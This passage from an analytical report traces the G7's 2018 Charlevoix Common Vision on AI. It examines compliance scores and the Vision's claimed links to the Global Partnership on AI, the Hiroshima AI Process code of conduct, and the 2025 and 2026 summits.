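| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 100% | Exploring ways to share AI research and best practices |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 94% | Rallying partners around a human-centric approach |
| 2023 | 6 | 1 | 100% | Having ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process |
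| 2024 | 25 | 0 | None | None |

The group had assessed four of 57 promises, about 7 percent. Each assessment has the same weight in the average, so the reskilling score, the only one for Charlevoix, counts as much as the score for the one promise from 2019. The average also depends on which promises the group chose. Governments could keep the three later ones largely through meetings and diplomacy, while the reskilling promise, which has the lowest score, mainly concerns domestic programs.

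The table also omits an assessment that the G7 Research Group had already published. Its *Digital Economy* (2025) gives an interim score of 88 percent for a 2024 promise to make AI at work more inclusive. Adding this score would lower the average only to about 91 percent, but five assessments would still be very few.

In June 2026, Kirton gave a much lower figure, 74 percent, for compliance with the G7's commitments on AI and quantum technology, with the United States at 76 percent. These figures probably cover a broader subject, because Scott, a legal adviser to the group, reports the same two percentages for 22 assessed commitments on digital matters in general, some dating back to 2000. So the drop from 92 to 74 percent is not evidence that governments had stopped keeping their commitments on AI.

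### Whether the promises caused the action

Kirton concludes from the scores that what G7 leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". But the scores do not show whether the promises caused the actions. The Global Governance Program tells analysts that they do not need to show strict causality, and that a government may get credit for fulfilling a promise by chance. In some cases, a government can even get full marks for something it finished before the summit and did not reverse. The researchers themselves warn that nobody can assume a G7 promise caused an action without tracing in detail how the government reached its decision.

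The G7 Research Group assessed a similar promise in the communiqué, where the leaders resolved to ensure that all workers had the skills and education needed to adapt to emerging technologies. The group counted AI among these technologies. Its final report gave all eight members +1, including the United States, although Trump had withdrawn his endorsement of the communiqué.

The first evidence for Canada is a grant of C$2.8 million for labor market information in the trucking industry, which a minister announced five days after the summit. The second is an agreement of 27 June to give Alberta more than C$1.7 billion over six years for training and other help for workers. Officials had almost certainly prepared both before the leaders met. The Alberta agreement added funding for about 124,000 more workers, a substantial number but far from all workers in Canada. The perfect score is better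 evidence that governments were funding relevant programs than that they met the standard in the text.

To show that the Vision itself had an effect, a researcher would need evidence that a compliance score does not require, such as a budget request that cited the Vision or a government plan that changed after June 2018 for reasons officials attributed to the summit.

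## What links the statement to the Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima AI Process

The Vision could have shaped what the G7 governments later did together even if it changed little inside their countries. Kirton makes the boldest claim of this kind, writing that Canada "invented the G7's and thus the global governance of AI" at Charlevoix. More commonly, the Vision is described as a precursor of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body for expert work on AI, and of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on generative and other advanced AI. "Precursor" could mean that later authors cited the Vision, that they reused its wording, or, in a much weaker sense, only that the same governments sponsored the Vision and the later projects.

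### From a study group to the Global Partnership on AI

GPAI began with the Canada–France statement of 7 June 2018, issued two days before the Vision. In the text published by Global Affairs Canada, the two countries' ministers for innovation and research called for an "international study group" on AI, where government experts would work with scientists and people from industry and civil society. They would analyze research independently, share results and best practices, and identify the consequences of using AI. A "small permanent structure" would support the group. A task force would report by the end of the year on how to set up the group.

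In point 5 of the Vision, the leaders promised only dialogue. They did not mention the study group, although two of them had just backed it in the Canada–France statement. That statement came before the Vision and so could not cite it. Both documents drew on the Montreal ministers' statement, but neither was based on the other.

The conference that the innovation ministers had planned in March took place in Montreal on 6 December 2018. According to the Government of Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), about 150 participants discussed "Enabling the Responsible Adoption of AI". The leaders had promised this kind of dialogue in point 5, but the ministers had already agreed to the conference ten weeks before the leaders met, and the Canadian government credits only the ministers' statement for it.

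At the conference, Canada and France announced a mandate for the study group, which they had renamed the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The mandate, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, gives the Canada–France statement as its only background. The panel would write reports at its members' request, set up working groups and look for gaps in the work of other international organizations. WIRED reported that the panel was modeled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

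The G7's *Chair's Summary* of a digital ministers' meeting in Paris lists Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the EU as having expressed interest by May 2019. The United States attended the meeting but is not on the list.

The next day, Canada and France released a draft of the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which listed ten shared values. Several of these, such as human-centric AI, trust and inclusion, overlap with the Vision. The draft goes much further than the Vision on human rights and democratic institutions. It also encourages investment in open models and open-source software, whereas the leaders at Charlevoix had mentioned source code only to protect companies from having to disclose it.

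The Government of Canada's news release *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), issued with the draft, describes the panel as "a key outcome" of the Canada–France statement. It mentions the Vision separately, as something else Canada had advanced during its presidency. Canada had good reason to link its own projects, so the lack of a link here is fairly good evidence that officials did not see the panel as a product of the Vision.

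The OECD adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in the same month. The Recommendation, known as the OECD AI Principles, contains five principles for trustworthy AI, including transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes the principles as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Trump administration signed on. *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2019) treated this as a rare case of Trump agreeing with other countries, and described the principles as "mostly fluffy stuff".

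Canada and France had planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. The G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019) uses the panel's new name, the Global Partnership on AI, but the leaders only "acknowledge" it as a Canadian and French proposal. They also "recognize the Italian and Canadian presidencies' work on the future of artificial intelligence". The last few words match the Vision's title, and this is the closest that any of these texts comes to citing it. The leaders' one promise on AI, however, borrows from the panel's draft declaration, including its mentions of "multidisciplinary research results" and best practices. Another phrase comes from the Canada–France statement, which describes AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth".

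The United States accepted that wording but still would not join. In January 2020, WIRED quoted Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer, who feared that the group would be "too heavy-handed" and would duplicate work at the OECD. Cédric O, the French digital minister, answered that democracies needed common rules to avoid China's model of using AI to control people. The American position counts against the idea that the Vision led to GPAI, because the United States had joined the Vision in June 2018 and then resisted the new body for well over a year.

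The United States ended its boycott of GPAI in May 2020. The White House op-ed *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) presented GPAI as part of a contest with authoritarian governments over how the world would use AI. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, said that American officials had worked hard to make clear that GPAI would not be "a standard-setting or policymaking body", according to the Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). Canada and France had originally proposed a study group, so they probably gave up little by accepting this limit, though Cédric O, France's digital minister, had hoped for common rules.

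On 28 May 2020, the G7 science ministers agreed to launch GPAI. Their declaration (G7, 2020) describes it as "envisioned under the 2018 and 2019 G7 Presidencies of Canada and France", a phrase that credits the two host countries without mentioning the Vision. Fourteen countries and the EU founded the body on 15 June. Their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (GPAI, 2020) cites the OECD Recommendation as the source of their shared values and does not cite the Vision.

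The founders set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. The leaders had also addressed the last two topics at Charlevoix, but so did most government papers on AI at the time. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, an announcement reposted by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, traces the partnership to the Canada–France statement, saying that the launch "crowns two years of work" to carry it out.

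GPAI had its secretariat at the OECD in Paris from the start, with expert centers in Paris and Montreal. In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD combined their work on AI under the GPAI name, forming what the OECD (2024) called an integrated partnership of 44 members. This dealt with the overlap Parker had complained about. When its council met in New Delhi in February 2026, GPAI (2026) still described its mission as "grounded in the OECD AI Principles".

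### The Hiroshima AI Process

The link to the Hiroshima AI Process is weaker still. At their 2023 Hiroshima summit, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), cooperate with the OECD and GPAI, and hold their discussions by the end of the year. Kirton quotes six promises on AI from the summit, and none mentions the Vision. One contains the phrase "our common vision and goal of trustworthy AI", but this is ordinary diplomatic language, and the word "trustworthy" does not appear in the 2018 text.

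The Hiroshima AI Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI systems. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that the code reflects the Hiroshima principles and builds on the OECD AI Principles. Among earlier G7 texts, the code is arguably closest to Japan's 2016 proposal, since Japan had also wanted non-binding guidance for developers. The leaders at Charlevoix encouraged "voluntary codes of conduct" in point 10, but only for digital security.

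The two texts also do different jobs:

| | The Vision | Hiroshima code of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | G7 governments | Organizations that develop advanced AI |
| Technology | AI in general | Advanced AI systems |
| What they should do | Mostly promote, support or encourage activity by others | Manage the risks of their own systems |
| Monitoring | No procedure in the text | Public reports through the OECD |
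| Obligation | Political promise | Voluntary |

Monitoring is the biggest practical difference. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organizations apply the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a pilot, the OECD opened a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Organizations fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers, which anyone can compare. The questions cover risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, safety research, benefits to society and content authentication (ways to show where a piece of content came from).

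CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not endorse or certify the organizations it lists. A published report is therefore a company's own account of its practices, which is limited evidence but more than the leaders asked of anyone in 2018.

Participation has been modest. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists 25 reporting organizations as of 4 May 2026, so the total seems not to have grown in about a year.

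The OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026 to attract more organizations. The new questionnaire is simpler for small companies, covers AI agents, and asks different questions of organizations that build models, build applications or use them. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organizations that had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, a preparatory school and RATP, the Paris transit operator. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, though organizations can report without pledging first. The cutoff for the OECD's next review is 1 September 2026. Adding more organizations will do little for the safety of advanced AI if most of them only use other companies' models.

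G7 digital ministers, meeting in Paris at the time of the launch, welcomed the new version. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that they also backed a "Vision on AI Openness" to clarify terms and support access to open-source and open-weight AI, the latter being models whose developers publish the weights. The ministers were promoting voluntary openness, which is compatible with point 12's objection to forced disclosure.

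### Kananaskis, 2025

Canada next held the presidency in 2025 and hosted the summit at Kananaskis, Alberta. Because Canada had also hosted the Charlevoix summit, this was where the G7 was most likely to refer back to the Vision. The leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", from which Kirton lists 47 promises. None of them mentions Charlevoix, though several name the Hiroshima AI Process or GPAI, and one builds on an Italian report from 2024.

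Most of the promises are about getting people to use AI. The leaders would publish a blueprint for small companies, arrange exchanges of skilled workers, and set up a network to share AI tools among governments. They also asked ministers for a work plan on AI and energy. Point 7 of the 2018 vision had also covered small firms, but in one sentence.

Kirton argues that Canada deliberately moved the emphasis from risks to rewards. By his count, 21 of 24 promises on AI dealt with risks in 2018, compared with 8 of 47 in 2025. The 2018 figure looks too high. Of the 23 promises he lists from the Vision, 12 name privacy, security, safety, transparency, bias, misuse or human intervention. The other 11 concern topics such as apprenticeships, companies' use of AI, support for caregivers and women's role in developing AI. To reach 21, he must have counted at least eight of those 11, perhaps because unemployment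 and exclusion are also risks.

He was stricter about 2025. He counted a promise to prepare workers for "AI-driven transitions", but not one to encourage girls to study science and technology. Treating 2018 the same way would add the Vision's four promises on skills and jobs, for a total of 16 out of 23. The shift he describes is real on any of these counts, but the drop from between half and 70 percent in 2018 to 17 percent in 2025 is smaller than the drop from 88 percent that he reports.

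The Vision's wording did survive at Kananaskis, in a statement on a different technology. The G7's *Kananaskis Common Vision for the Future of Quantum Technologies* (2025) concerns computers, sensors and communications that exploit quantum physics. Its drafters copied the title, with "quantum technologies" in place of "artificial intelligence", and adapted several of the points:

| Subject | The Vision, 2018 | Quantum vision, 2025 |
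|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (point 4) | Women and members of underrepresented or marginalized groups "as creators, stakeholders, leaders and decision-makers at all stages" | "All stakeholders", followed by the same phrase |
| Trade (point 12) | "An open and fair market environment", with free flow of information and action against discriminatory trade practices | The same opening, but "among like-minded partners" and with measures against leaks of sensitive technologies |
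| Skills (points 3 and 8) | Apprenticeships, computer science and STEM education, especially for women, girls and those at risk of being left behind | The same kinds of education, plus mentorship, for everyone, "including women as well as communities left behind by globalization" |

The edit to point 4 left an odd sentence in which the leaders support opportunities for stakeholders to take part as stakeholders. It also removed the original aim of bringing in people whom developers tend to leave out. The text now mentions women only in the passage on skills.

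The change to point 12 matters more. In 2018 the leaders objected to governments that force foreign companies to hand over technology. By 2025 they wanted to keep sensitive technology within a group of trusted countries, and they no longer mentioned data localization or source code.

The leaders also added a joint working group, which the Vision had lacked, to continue the work. They judged a global regulatory framework for quantum technologies "not yet appropriate". Ministers meeting in Montreal that December cited the quantum vision by name in the G7's ministerial declaration (2025) and set out to advance its priorities.

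### Evian, June 2026

France hosted the next summit, at Evian from 15 to 17 June 2026. None of the nine joint statements the French president listed at his closing press conference (Macron, 2026) is mainly about AI. The main agreement on AI is a paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of AI, including its effects on finance, productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another.

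Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, also quotes an agreement on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. This aim is more technical than anything in the Vision, but the passage he quotes does not specify who would evaluate the models.

The chief executives of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined the leaders for a working session on the last day. Access to American models had become an urgent issue after the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The American allies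 present worried that the US government could cut off their access.

Macron said the leaders had also agreed to work on a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to finalize it. He traced the G7's work on regulating AI to GPAI and its backing from France and Canada.
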